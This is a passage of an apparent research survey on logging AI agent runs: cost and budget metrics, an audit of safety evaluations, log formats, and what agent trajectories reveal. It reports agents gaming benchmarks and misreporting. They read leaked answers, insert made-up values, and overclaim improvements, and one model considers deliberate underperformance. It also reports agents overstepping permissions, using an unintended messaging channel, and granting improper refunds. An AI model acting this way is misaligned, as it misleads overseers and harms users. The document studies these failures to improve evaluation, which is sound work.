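| Risk | none | irreversible |

The comparison costs 200 times as much as the deletion, so a reader needs the risk entry to see which event deserves attention.

Liu and Li define the cost of a trajectory as the sum over its events. This works for tokens and money, which total 60,300 tokens and $0.201 here. But their proposed log stores risk as one of five categories, from "none" to "irreversible", and gives no scale for adding them. The evaluator could instead report the number of events in each category, here one "none" and one "irreversible". Turning the categories into numbers would bring back the problem of choosing severity weights.

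Keeping the costs separate also leaves some trajectories unranked. Liu and Li call a run misaligned if a feasible alternative would achieve at least as much at a lower cost. Suppose saving a copy first would add 2,000 tokens and one cent, but make the deletion reversible. Neither version is better on all three measures, so the definition doesn't rank them. An evaluator who counted only money would classify the backup as waste because it adds a cent.

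Liu and Li also warn that savings can shift work onto people. If an agent skips its own checks to save tokens, an employee may have to do them, and a log of the agent's activity won't include that time.

### Counting the cost of failed runs

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task.

| Run | Outcome | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | $0.40 | 4 minutes |
| 2 | success | $0.50 | 5 minutes |
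| 3 | success | $0.60 | 6 minutes |
| 4 | failure | $1.40 | 14 minutes |
| 5 | failure | $0.10 | 1 minute |

The cost per attempt is $3.00 / 5 = $0.60. This is the right figure for estimating the bill for a known number of runs, but it makes agents that fail quickly look better. An agent that gave up at once on every task would have the lowest cost per attempt. Comparisons of time and memory use between systems have the same problem. NanoBot did at least as well as OpenClaw with no more time or memory on 18 of the 23 tasks, but on ten of those both systems failed, and NanoBot only used fewer resources.

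The cost per success divides all spending, including spending on failures, by the number of successes:

cost per success = total cost / successes = cost per attempt / success rate.

Here the cost per success is $3.00 / 3 = $1.00, twice the average cost of the three successful runs. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, this is also what a company should expect to pay if it keeps trying until one works. That doesn't hold if the agent can never complete some of the tasks, because retrying those won't help.

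Checking which runs succeeded also costs money. If an employee checks each of the five results at $5 each, the total rises to $28 and the cost per success to $9.33. Halving the price of tokens would then save the company only about 5 percent.

The lunar rover study gives a failed run an infinite time. The five times become 4, 5, 6, ∞ and ∞ minutes, with a median of 6. The median of the recorded times is 5, because the run that failed after one minute counts as a fast one. A single failure makes the mean infinite, so the mean is no longer usable. If a third run had failed, the median would also be infinite, correctly showing that the agent doesn't finish in a typical run. But this method treats a failure after one minute the same as a failure after 14, so the actual times should be recorded as well.

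Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of the eight models solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The increase was less than 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi K2. The models probably used more because they have no reliable way to recognise a problem they can't solve.

### How a limit changes measured ability

Liu and colleagues varied the tool-call budget for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The agent had separate but equal limits on searches and on opening pages. In one condition, the harness showed the agent its remaining budgets after each tool call. The last column of the table is the cost per question divided by the share of correct answers.

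| Limit per tool | Agent sees its budget | Correct | Average searches | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| 30 | no | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| 100 | no | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| 10 | yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

Without the display, the agent averaged only 14 searches out of a possible 100, because it usually stopped once it thought it had an answer or was stuck. With the display and a limit of 10 searches, it did about as well as it had without the display and a limit of 100.

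These differences are small. The 12.6 percent figure has a margin of 1.2 points over three runs, and the gain from raising the limit from 30 to 100 came with almost no extra searching, so part of it may be noise. The evidence that the display helps is stronger, because at a limit of 100 it raised accuracy for all three models on all three search benchmarks.

An evaluator can also estimate results at several limits from one set of long runs, by counting how many had finished by each point. Salman and colleagues did this for time and found that NanoBot had fully completed three tasks within 10 seconds and OpenClaw one, but that each had completed five within 30 seconds. This method assumes that an agent would behave the same way under a shorter limit, which is doubtful if it can see the limit and adjust its plan.

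### Do agents notice that they are running out?

Agents are poor at predicting how many tokens they will need. Bai and colleagues asked models to estimate their token use before starting a task. The correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. The estimates could also be expensive, because the models were allowed to explore the code first. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, making the estimate cost more than twice as much as doing the task.

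*BAGEN* tests whether predictions improve during a run. The researchers recorded complete runs without a limit, then replayed each one to the same model. At each turn, they asked the model to either give a range for the remaining resource use or declare the task impossible. The study covered five models in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, software problems and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space.

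In all 20 combinations of model and environment, models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. Models that were better at a task did not always make better estimates. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 75.8 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 71.1 percent, but the resources still needed fell within Opus's estimated range only 23.1 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent for Sonnet. The paper reports a correlation of about 0.35 between ability and budget awareness, but it gives this number for three different pairs of measures, so the individual results are more informative.

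Models usually recognised failure late, but stopping each run at the first declaration of "impossible" would still have saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. The success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most, but it also declared successful runs impossible most often. These savings come from replayed runs and don't subtract the tokens needed to ask the model for this judgement at every turn, so a live system would save less.

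### What to record about the limit

A score depends on the size of the limit and on what the agent is told about it, so the per-episode record should include both. It should also show what the harness did as the limit approached. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the harness reports the agent's use after every tenth of the budget and, when nine tenths is gone, prompts it to finish. If the agent hasn't finished when the budget runs out, the harness submits the most recent output, which could be correct. Inspect would nearly always mark such an episode incorrect, so the same agent could get different scores from two harnesses with the same budget.

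Without the limit, a reader also can't tell how much exposure to irreversible harm the evaluation allowed.

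## What do evaluations record now, and what should the log contain?

Most published evaluations of agent safety leave out much of the information described so far. The main evidence is Bouke's audit of 102 evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. The audit also covers 22 incidents from the same period in which an agent went beyond what its operator had permitted, or tried to.

### What the audit found

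Bouke searched preprint listings, conference proceedings, incident databases and the publications of developers and safety institutes, then followed citations in both directions. Bouke stopped searching when two consecutive rounds of queries found nothing new. An evaluation qualified if the agent acted over more than one step and the evaluation measured unauthorised actions, stopping, shortcuts that break the task's instructions, budget exhaustion or persistence. An incident qualified only if the developer, the evaluator or a public authority had published its own account.

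Bouke then answered the same questions about every evaluation. The table shows four of them.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a safe stop a full outcome, separate from failure? | 26 | 11 | 64 | 1 |
| Is an exhausted budget separate from failure? | 10 | 10 | 79 | 3 |
| Are blocked out-of-scope attempts separate from successful ones? | 11 | 12 | 79 | 0 |
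| Can readers get the trajectory of every step? | 20 | 6 | 33 | 43 |

Evaluators record overstepping much more often than stopping. Of the 102 evaluations, 87 count out-of-scope effects or shortcuts that break the instructions, but only 20 of these also treat a safe stop as a full outcome. Ninety don't state whether the agent knew its budget. The evaluations use 17 different units for an attempt, from one tool call to one minute of clock time, so their hazards aren't comparable.

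No evaluation released everything that Bouke's model needs. The closest was a study of reasoning effort with 840 trajectories. It recorded both blocked and successful attempts and separated exhausted budgets from failures, but it had no category for stopping.

### How reliable are the counts?

A second reader answered the main questions for all 22 incidents and 30 of the evaluations without seeing the first reader's answers. On the detailed questions about evaluations, the two readers agreed between 50 and 80 percent of the time. They agreed least on what counted as an attempt in the evaluation and on whether its trajectories had been released.

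Bouke then had 50 evaluations coded a third time under stricter rules, and 57 of the 550 resulting answers matched neither earlier reading. The other 52 evaluations were read only once, so their answers are probably less accurate.

These errors do not change the main conclusions. Even if every doubtful case counted in the evaluators' favour, fewer than half of the evaluations (44) would have a category for safe stops.

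A "no" on blocked attempts or exhausted budgets can also mean that the paper didn't mention the distinction. The counts therefore describe what evaluators publish, and some evaluators may keep better logs than their papers show.

The questions come from Bouke's own model, so an evaluation can do badly by omitting something it had no need to measure. For example, a test of whether an agent can break out of a sandbox may have little need to measure whether it stops safely. Some of Bouke's readings of the evaluations are also doubtful. Bouke treats Yu and colleagues' attempt and effect rates as measurements from the same runs, although their simulated bank allowed effects in only some of those runs.

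### Why feasibility belongs in the record

A task is feasible if the agent can complete it within its permissions. Bouke found evidence that the task was infeasible in six of the 22 incidents, and for nine others the reports don't include enough information to tell. The two readers agreed on feasibility for only 55 percent of incidents, mostly because one inferred an answer where the other put "unknown".

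The best evidence that feasibility matters comes from OpenAI's technical report on a 2026 incident. Some agents working on separate tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, began exchanging messages through a shared channel that wasn't meant for messaging. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel.

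Bouke turns these figures into a ratio. If agents discussed D tasks in total, then

share of never-solved tasks discussed = 0.93 × D / 198

share of solved tasks discussed = 0.07 × D / 700

ratio = (0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47.

The ratio doesn't depend on D, the number of tasks the agents discussed, because D cancels out. If D were 100, the agents would have discussed 93 of the 198 never-solved tasks (47 percent) and 7 of the 700 solved ones (1 percent). Because the 93 percent is rounded, the true ratio could be from about 44 to 51.

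The ratio doesn't mean that an agent was 47 times as likely to overstep at each attempt, because agents probably spent longer on the tasks they couldn't solve and so had more opportunities. OpenAI also found that agents with more reasoning tokens were more likely to join the channel. Some never-solved tasks may be possible but very hard. Still, an evaluation made up only of solvable tasks could miss most of this behaviour, so readers need to know how many of the tasks were feasible to interpret a violation rate.

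Feasibility can also explain results that seem to conflict. Bouke reads a chart in OpenAI's report as showing that almost no agents joined the channel at the three lowest levels of reasoning effort, but about 7 percent did at the highest. The study with 840 trajectories found no unauthorised tool calls at low or maximum effort, but its tasks were feasible and its harness blocked the prohibited tools. Its agents did probe the rules more often at maximum effort, which a count of violations alone would omit.

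The log should have a separate field for the agent's belief about feasibility. Bouke lists one incident at the UK AI Security Institute as an infeasible task, but the institute's report says that a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe incorrectly that there was no solution. An agent may behave the same way whether a task is impossible or only seems so, but the evaluator would have to fix the task in the first case and the prompt in the second.

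### A row for every step

Bouke proposes a record with one row per attempt and the following fields.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | The run, task, model and agent, and a label shared by runs with a common task or environment |
| Feasibility | Whether the agent can complete the task within its permissions, only by exceeding them, or not at all |
| Budget | The number of attempts allowed, and whether the agent knows it |
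| Attempt number | Counted from 1, in a unit chosen beforehand |
| Event | Completion, safe stop, blocked attempt, out-of-scope effect, halt by a monitor, ordinary continuation or another ending |
| Effect | Whether an out-of-scope attempt succeeded |
| Stop attempt | Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the harness let it |
| Monitor | None, watching only, or halted the run |
| After an effect | Any detection, recovery or stop that followed |
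| Ending | Whether the run ended at this attempt or the budget cut it off |
| Source | Where to find the raw trajectory |

The stop field would record cases like the failed abort command in Anthropic's investigation. That is the only case in the 22 incident reports where the reader learns whether the agent had a way to stop.

The effect field needs an entry for every out-of-scope attempt, including those that failed. Incident reports rarely include the number of earlier attempts the environment blocked, because people write them after something has gone wrong and describe the attempt that succeeded. In one evaluation that logged both attempts and successes, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. Logging only the successes would have put the violation rate at 12 percent instead of 92.

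The source field lets an evaluator check a row against the full text. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the trajectory of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. A table of steps is much easier to search, but it contains only what someone chose to record.

The proposal is almost untested. Bouke specified how three public benchmarks would fit the record, tried it on one, and used a short run with a small model to check the software that estimates the hazards.

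### Fields for the other metrics

Bouke's record has no fields for reversibility, confidence or resources, and only one brief field for recovery. The additions below combine the measurements discussed so far. They are not part of Bouke's proposal or an established standard.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Constraint | The rule broken, the severity, and whether code or a judge detected it |
| Reversibility | Exact, with some loss, or none, with the method, the deadline and who has permission |
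| Preconditions | What had to be true before the action, whether it was, and whether the agent checked |
| Committed changes | What the affected system changed, according to its own records |
| Confidence | The question, the answer, and the point in the run when the evaluator asked |
| Faults | A label for each fault, with the times of the fault, detection, start of repair, restored state and resumed progress |
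| Resources | Tokens by type, money, time, tool calls and human time |

The log should record whether each action that changes something can be undone, even if the action breaks no rule, because a permitted deletion can do as much damage as a forbidden one.

The table below shows the record for an episode like the first one, in which the database agent removes 14 duplicate customers. This time, the agent also requests the forbidden payments table. The task is feasible, the budget is 30 steps, the agent doesn't know the budget, and there is no monitor. The table omits these entries because they are the same in every row.

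| Step | Action and response | Event | Can anyone undo it? | Confidence | Fault | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for duplicates and finds 14 pairs | continuation | no change | | | 2,100 | 4 |
| 2 | Requests the payments table, and the database denies access | blocked attempt | no change | | | 900 | 2 |
| 3 | Exports the older records, but the tool times out | continuation | no change | | fault 1 occurs | 1,000 | 30 |
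| 4 | Exports them again, and the tool writes the file | continuation | yes, by deleting the file | | fault 1 repaired | 800 | 6 |
| 5 | Deletes the 14 older records | continuation | yes, from the file | 95% that the file is complete | | 1,200 | 3 |
| 6 | Repeats the search and finds no pairs | continuation | no change | | | 1,500 | 4 |
| 7 | Reports that the work is done | completion | no change | 90% that the task is complete | | 500 | 2 |

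Summing the rows gives the per-episode record: completed in 7 steps, 1 out-of-scope attempt, 0 out-of-scope effects, 1 fault repaired at the next step, 14 deletions that can be undone, 8,000 tokens and 51 seconds. This agent would get a perfect result if its final database were compared with the intended one, because the request at step 2 changed nothing.

Step 5 has the precondition that the file contains all 14 records, and the entry for that precondition should read "true, not checked by the agent". The blank confidence entries mean the evaluator didn't ask the agent how confident it was.

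### Which fields can the agent fill in?

An agent can report its own confidence, its reasons for stopping and whether it believes the task is feasible. But it shouldn't be the source for what happened to the environment, as a pilot experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) shows. An agent repeatedly edited a website to increase signups, and a simulator it couldn't access calculated how many visitors would sign up after each edit.

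In the experiment's nine runs of six edits each, the agent claimed that all 54 edits were improvements, but 56 percent of them left the measured result unchanged or lowered it. A log field based on the agent's claims would have recorded every edit as an improvement.

Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an edit, with 18 edits for each. The first relied on the agent's own report. In the second, a stronger model, told to be critical and to reject by default, read the edit and all the site's files. The third used the simulator's count.

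- The agent's report led to the acceptance of all 18 edits. Average signups peaked at 95 and then fell to 77 as harmful edits accumulated.
- The stronger model accepted nine edits, and the reported percentages imply that four of these reduced signups. It also rejected three of the eight real improvements.
- The simulator's count accepted only real improvements, as it had to by design, and average signups reached 113.

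The stronger model's mistakes were reasonable. For example, it accepted a short testimonial-style addition above the signup button, and signups fell by 10. It could not have predicted from the files how the simulated visitors would react.

Success on a second task meant meeting five visible requirements, such as including an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The same model made no mistakes on this task because it could check each requirement in the files, but the agent's own report was still wrong half the time.

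These numbers come from one agent and one simulated site, and Park and Choi note that the size of the effect depends on how they set up the simulator. But the comparison suggests a sensible division of the fields:

- The environment should supply blocked attempts, effects, committed changes, the success of a repair, and the final outcome whenever it isn't visible in the agent's work.
- The harness should supply times, tokens, limits, and whether it carried out a request to stop.
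- The task's designer should supply feasibility and the list of permitted actions.
- The agent should supply its confidence and beliefs, which the evaluator stores as claims.
- An LLM judge can fill in fields whose evidence is all in the trajectory, such as whether the agent asked for clarification.

Environment data can also mislead if the measure is too narrow. When the agent removed a step that verified email addresses, the simulator counted more signups. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts, and many companies would consider rejecting it the better decision.

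### What can a log settle without new runs?

A company that has logged thousands of episodes may want to know how a change would affect the agent's risk. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study how much of this can be learned from the existing log. Their main example is a gate that scores each tool call for risk and intervenes when the score is above a threshold.

Their method goes through each logged episode and works out the first step at which the new gate would have intervened. Suppose an agent made four tool calls with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the threshold is 0.94. The gate would intervene at the third call. There are three cases:

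- If the gate never intervenes, the episode would have gone as logged.
- If the gate ends the episode, the company has to decide how to count it. Zhao and colleagues count it as a failure, include any harm done before the stop, and assume none afterwards.
- If the gate refuses the call and lets the agent try something else, the log can't show what the agent would have done next.

All three assume that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't know about the gate.

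To test the method, Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 episodes of an agent working in a command-line sandbox with no gate intervening. They then considered two gates that refuse risky calls and let the agent continue. The company would approve a gate if it could show with 95 percent confidence that at most 25 percent of episodes caused harm and at least 37 percent succeeded.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
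|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a refused call | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Harm rate, after rerunning the affected episodes | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live tests | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | reject | approve |

The log alone was not enough to make either decision, because both ranges include 25 percent. A larger log would not have helped, because it still would have contained no refusals. Treating each refusal as the end of the episode would have put gate 1's harm rate at 24.45 percent and led to the gate's approval.

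The researchers had saved the sandbox's state before every high-scoring call, so they could restart each affected episode from the point of refusal. These reruns led to the same decisions as the live tests and used 15 percent as many calls to the agent. A smaller live test might have been enough, but even that would have needed about twice as many calls as the reruns.

The log also needs to record the step at which each harm occurred. For a gate that ends the episode, Zhao and colleagues could show from 300 episodes that the harm rate was at most 6.4 percent. When they recorded only whether harm occurred, and not when, this upper limit rose to 15.9 percent. Without the timing, an evaluator can't tell whether the gate would have prevented the harm or acted too late. A log containing only the timing of harm, the risk scores, the cost of each step and the outcome gave the same limit as the full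 record.

Other changes are harder to assess:

- **A new model.** The new model didn't reproduce any of 99 logged episodes, even with the same inputs and random seeds, so the old log settled nothing about its risk.
- **Longer episodes.** With up to 40 steps per episode, the range for a gate that allows retries widened to between 4 and 47 percent, because more episodes included a refusal.
- **An agent that knows about the gate.** When the prompt announced the gate, the agent gave up in 181 of 400 episodes, which was more than the log had predicted.
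- **Two agents in sequence.** When a second agent took over the first one's files, it caused harm in 11.5 percent of episodes. Testing it with a clean set of files gave 17.8 percent, but starting from the files as the first agent had left them gave about 12 percent.

A company that expects to change its agent should therefore save risk scores, random seeds and the state of the environment before risky calls. It should also log runs under the most permissive gate that is safe, because a log can show where a stricter gate would have stopped the agent but not what the agent would have done under a looser one. Zhao and colleagues tested agents from only one family of open-weight models, none of which was trying to avoid oversight. They restored saved files but not everything else that might affect a run.

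### What do current log formats contain?

Two existing formats cover many of these fields. The table compares Inspect with the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF), which lets different agents store their trajectories in the same way.

| Information | Inspect | ATIF 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their results | yes | yes |
| Tokens and times | yes | yes |
| Limit that ended the run | yes | no |
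| Blocked attempts | partly, from approval decisions and tool errors | only in the tool's response |
| Feasibility, safe stops, reversibility, stated confidence | custom fields only | custom fields only |

According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, Inspect's episode record includes the token, message and time limits that applied to the run. If the operator changes a limit during the run, the record contains the new value. The record also separates total time from working time, which excludes most waiting, such as time spent waiting for a human's approval.

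The field for the limit that ended a run can also apply to a run that a monitor halted. One documented reason is "Tool call approver requested termination." An evaluator who counted every entry in this field as an exhausted budget would mix two kinds of ending that should be kept separate.

According to UK AISI's documentation, Inspect can also log whether an approver accepted, changed, rejected or escalated a tool call, or ended the run because of it. An approver might reject a permitted action because it is badly timed, so a rejected call isn't necessarily an out-of-scope attempt. The evaluator still has to supply the list of permitted actions. Inspect accepts custom data for each episode and custom events at any step, which can hold the missing fields.

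*Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes how Harbor, a framework for running agents, converts logs from Claude Code, Codex and other agents into one format. Each step can include the agent's message and reasoning, the cost, the number of cached tokens and the probability of each token, which could be used to measure confidence. Harbor's validation tool checks the order of steps, the format of timestamps and whether each result belongs to a tool call. A file can pass these checks without recording whether the agent followed its rules.

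*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points to OpenTelemetry for tracing agents in live use. OpenTelemetry is a set of conventions that some companies have adopted.

These formats are still changing, so evaluators should log the version they used. Harbor's page covers ATIF 1.4, but PyPI's *atif*, an independent package, already implements version 1.8. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists several corrections to Inspect from October 2026 alone. One stopped logged model inputs and outputs from changing when an agent later edited a message. Others fixed an undercount of token use and prevented an agent's commands from bypassing the transcript.

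## What do trajectories show that scores miss?

Researchers who read trajectories find successes that the agent didn't earn, failures that weren't its fault, and broken rules and serious mistakes that didn't affect the score.

### Shortcuts and costly mistakes

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The team published its first results in 2025, after 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The strongest models were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now old. The team then searched 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model (here GPT-5) to look for behaviour the user describes.

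On AssistantBench, whose questions require web research, agents came across the benchmark's own answers in eight cases, either in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper. In two of the three published examples, the agent carried on without using the answer. Agents took other shortcuts on CORE-Bench, which requires them to rerun the code behind published research. One agent read an axis label in the code instead of running it, and another inserted made-up values after the code failed.

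The most expensive mistakes came from τ-bench's airline tasks. One agent paid for a flight with the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the payment. Another charged $2,010 to a customer whose budget was $1,000. Both agents would have scored zero, the same as an agent that did nothing.

Kapoor and colleagues write that agents often take such actions, but they give no rate. Their eight printed examples show that these mistakes happen, but can't be used to estimate how often. All eight come from a scaffold that the team excluded from the scores because its prompt contained examples from the benchmark's test set. The team found this leak only by analysing the logs, after spending about $1,000 on runs with that scaffold. Without that analysis, it might have published inflated scores.

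### Three threats to validity and four principles

Kirgis and colleagues group such findings by the conclusion they undermine:

- **Internal validity** is whether the score reflects the agent's ability. Looking up answers raises the score, and faulty grading can lower it. A scoring error in the software benchmark HCAST led to a 16 percent underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- **External validity** is whether the ability carries over to real use. In one study they cite, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench.
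- **Safety** is whether the agent did anything dangerous on the way. OpenAI's o3 considered doing badly on a test on purpose before answering honestly, and its final answer gave no sign of this.

They also propose four principles for analysing logs. The first is to decide which of these threats to investigate, because this sets the standard of proof. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, so the main concern is missing real cases. Estimating how a behaviour affects success requires both few missed cases and few false positives.

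The second principle is to keep a complete log. The third is to write explicit criteria and compare the resulting labels with human labels, preferably on episodes that were not used to write the criteria.

The fourth is to compare how common a behaviour is in failed and successful runs, because cheating that occurs only in failed runs doesn't inflate a score. The figures from Kapoor and colleagues show why this matters.

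| Behaviour | Benchmark | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an instruction | AssistantBench | 67% | 45% |
| Broke an instruction | CORE-Bench | 63% | 28% |
| Had a tool error | SciCode (scientific programming) | 98% | 100% |
| Met a barrier in the environment | AssistantBench | 56% | 2% |

On CORE-Bench, broken instructions were more than twice as common in failed runs, so they may explain some of the failures. Tool errors on SciCode occurred in almost every run, so they don't explain why some runs failed. The result in the last row looks strongest at least partly because the criteria for a barrier on AssistantBench required that the agent had not delivered a final answer, so a run with that label could hardly succeed.

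Agents that checked their work were between 13 and 87 percent more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. The link remained after the researchers controlled for benchmark, model and task, but it may not be causal, since an agent that is doing well may have more opportunity to check. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that removing an error might only have exposed the next one. To test this, they would have had to restart each run from the point of failure with the error corrected.

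### How a τ-bench score nearly doubled

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, using logs from 13 models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They concluded that the benchmark had understated the agents' rate of success in all five runs by nearly half. They reached this figure in five steps:

1. They looked for tasks with success rates below 5 percent across all agents, and for tasks that stronger models failed relatively often.
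2. They used these tasks to write criteria for a faulty task. A failure was the benchmark's fault only if the agent had followed the written policy and reasonably met the customer's request, but the answer key was wrong or the instructions were ambiguous.
3. Two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the criteria to the logs.
4. The researchers checked each task by hand and found faults in 25. Nine answer keys contradicted the policy, eight tasks had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.
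5. They dropped these 25 tasks and averaged the rest. The average pass^5 rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

They didn't regrade any episodes. Since each half of the benchmark has 25 tasks, the average x for the dropped half follows from

(40.0 + x) / 2 = 20.8, so x = 1.6 percent.

Dropping the half of a benchmark that agents almost always fail nearly doubles any score, whether the tasks are faulty or just hard. The conclusion therefore depends on the judgment that these tasks are faulty. A separate review by a team at Amazon supports that judgment for most of them. It flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of these 25.

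Even so, the 40 percent score covers only the remaining tasks, and nobody knows how agents would do on repaired versions of the others. If agents averaged y percent on those, the score for all 50 tasks would be (40 + y) / 2, which could be anything from 20 to 70 percent. The original score was too low by nearly half only if the repaired tasks were about as hard as the rest.

The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

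### Successes that break the rules

An agent can also pass while breaking rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this "corrupt success". They ran three models four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. A success counted in full only if the episode also passed six checks:

- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
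- It did what it told the customer it had done.
- The prices, dates and other data it gave matched what its tools had returned.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't.

| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Success with all six checks | Successes that failed a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
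| Kimi-K2-Thinking | retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The checks changed the ranking on retail tasks, where Mistral had more successes than Kimi but fewer that passed every check. They also greatly reduced measured consistency. GPT-5 succeeded in all four runs on 58 percent of retail tasks, but succeeded and passed every check in all four on only 24 percent.

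GPT-5 judged all three models, including itself. The researchers read all 131 airline successes it had marked as corrupt and confirmed 124. They didn't do the same for the successes it had passed, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher.

However, "corrupt" covers a wide range of faults. Depending on the model, 24 to 35 percent of the violations in the airline cases were actions against the policy. More than half were statements that didn't match the policy, the data or the agent's own actions. These all disqualify a success equally, but Cao and colleagues suggest that future work weight violations by risk.

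Errors in the benchmark may also have raised the figures. Kirgis and colleagues found nine tasks whose answer keys contradict the policy, so an agent can pass them only by breaking the policy. Any such tasks in the version that Cao and colleagues used would have produced corrupt successes that weren't the agent's fault.

### Violations that leave no trace in the final state

In *AgenTest*, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many violations a check of the final database would miss. Their software collects business rules from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and general knowledge of the industry. It then builds a test for each rule, with a suitable database and a simulated customer. They tested τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom agents with two models, and two researchers reviewed every run.

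In one example, Alice asks the agent to add a bag to a reservation that belongs to Bob. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The final database is the same as if Bob had made the request.

Among runs with a violation, the final state wasn't enough to detect it in 60 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 59 percent with Qwen-3.8-Flash. The database hadn't changed at all in 42 and 37 percent, respectively. In the other runs where the final state wasn't enough, as in Bob's case, an agent that followed the rules could have left the same data.

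Most of the simulated customers were trying to provoke a violation, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. When the customers behaved normally, DeepSeek broke the rule under test in 1.2 percent of 504 runs, compared with 7.7 percent of all 1,512 runs. The 60 percent is therefore a share of the roughly 116 runs in which it broke the rule.

The share of hidden violations also depends on which rules count. Quan and colleagues left out a rule against sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which DeepSeek broke in 69 percent of the normal tests. Breaking this rule would rarely affect the database, so including it would probably have made that share much larger.

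About half of the rules that DeepSeek broke (45 of 89) appeared in neither its instructions nor its tool descriptions, so these cases are weak evidence that the model ignores instructions. For example, nobody had told the agent to check that a reservation belonged to the customer asking about it. Quan and colleagues count these cases as defects of the whole system, which a developer might fix by changing the tools.

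### Would better benchmarks make logs unnecessary?

Many of these problems come from badly made benchmarks, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that fixing the benchmarks can't replace reading logs, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find, especially on long tasks.

The objection is partly right. Correcting τ-bench's 25 faulty tasks fixes them for every later user. Designers can also build many process checks into a benchmark. In the normal tests that Quan and colleagues ran, 85 percent of the checks were fixed rules that needed no LLM judge. But those rules cover tool calls as well as final states, so a benchmark that includes them reads the log automatically.

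Some cheating is also invisible in the finished work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In one type of task, two LLM judges agreed on 41 cases of cheating, and the evidence for all 41 came from the course of the run rather than from code that directly showed the cheating.

A benchmark that works well for one generation of models can also fail for the next. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 passing trajectories from five benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 and the later Claude Fable 5 both passed the same 49 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. Opus 4.7 cheated on 24 percent of them, and Fable 5 cheated on 73 percent. Agents often cheated by finding reference solutions that the designers had unintentionally left accessible.

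The trend then reversed. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated on 11 percent of the 36 tasks it passed, and GPT-6 Astra on none of its 96. The runs had different settings, so these figures aren't a clean comparison of the models. But the scores alone would not have shown that Fable 5's were much less trustworthy than GPT-6 Astra's.

Luo and colleagues also repaired some tasks. Blocking the route that agents had used sometimes left the same solution accessible by another route, so they had to check repairs by running agents on the task again and auditing the new passes. After the final repairs, no agent reached the protected solutions, and the audit classed every pass as legitimate. The repairs made the scores more trustworthy, but finding the faults and confirming that they were gone both involved reading trajectories.

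### Is log analysis any more reliable than a score?

Another objection is that log analysis replaces one imperfect measurement with another, because someone has to write the criteria and the LLM judge that applies them needs its own evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues answer that finding one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than doing the task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read transcripts competently.

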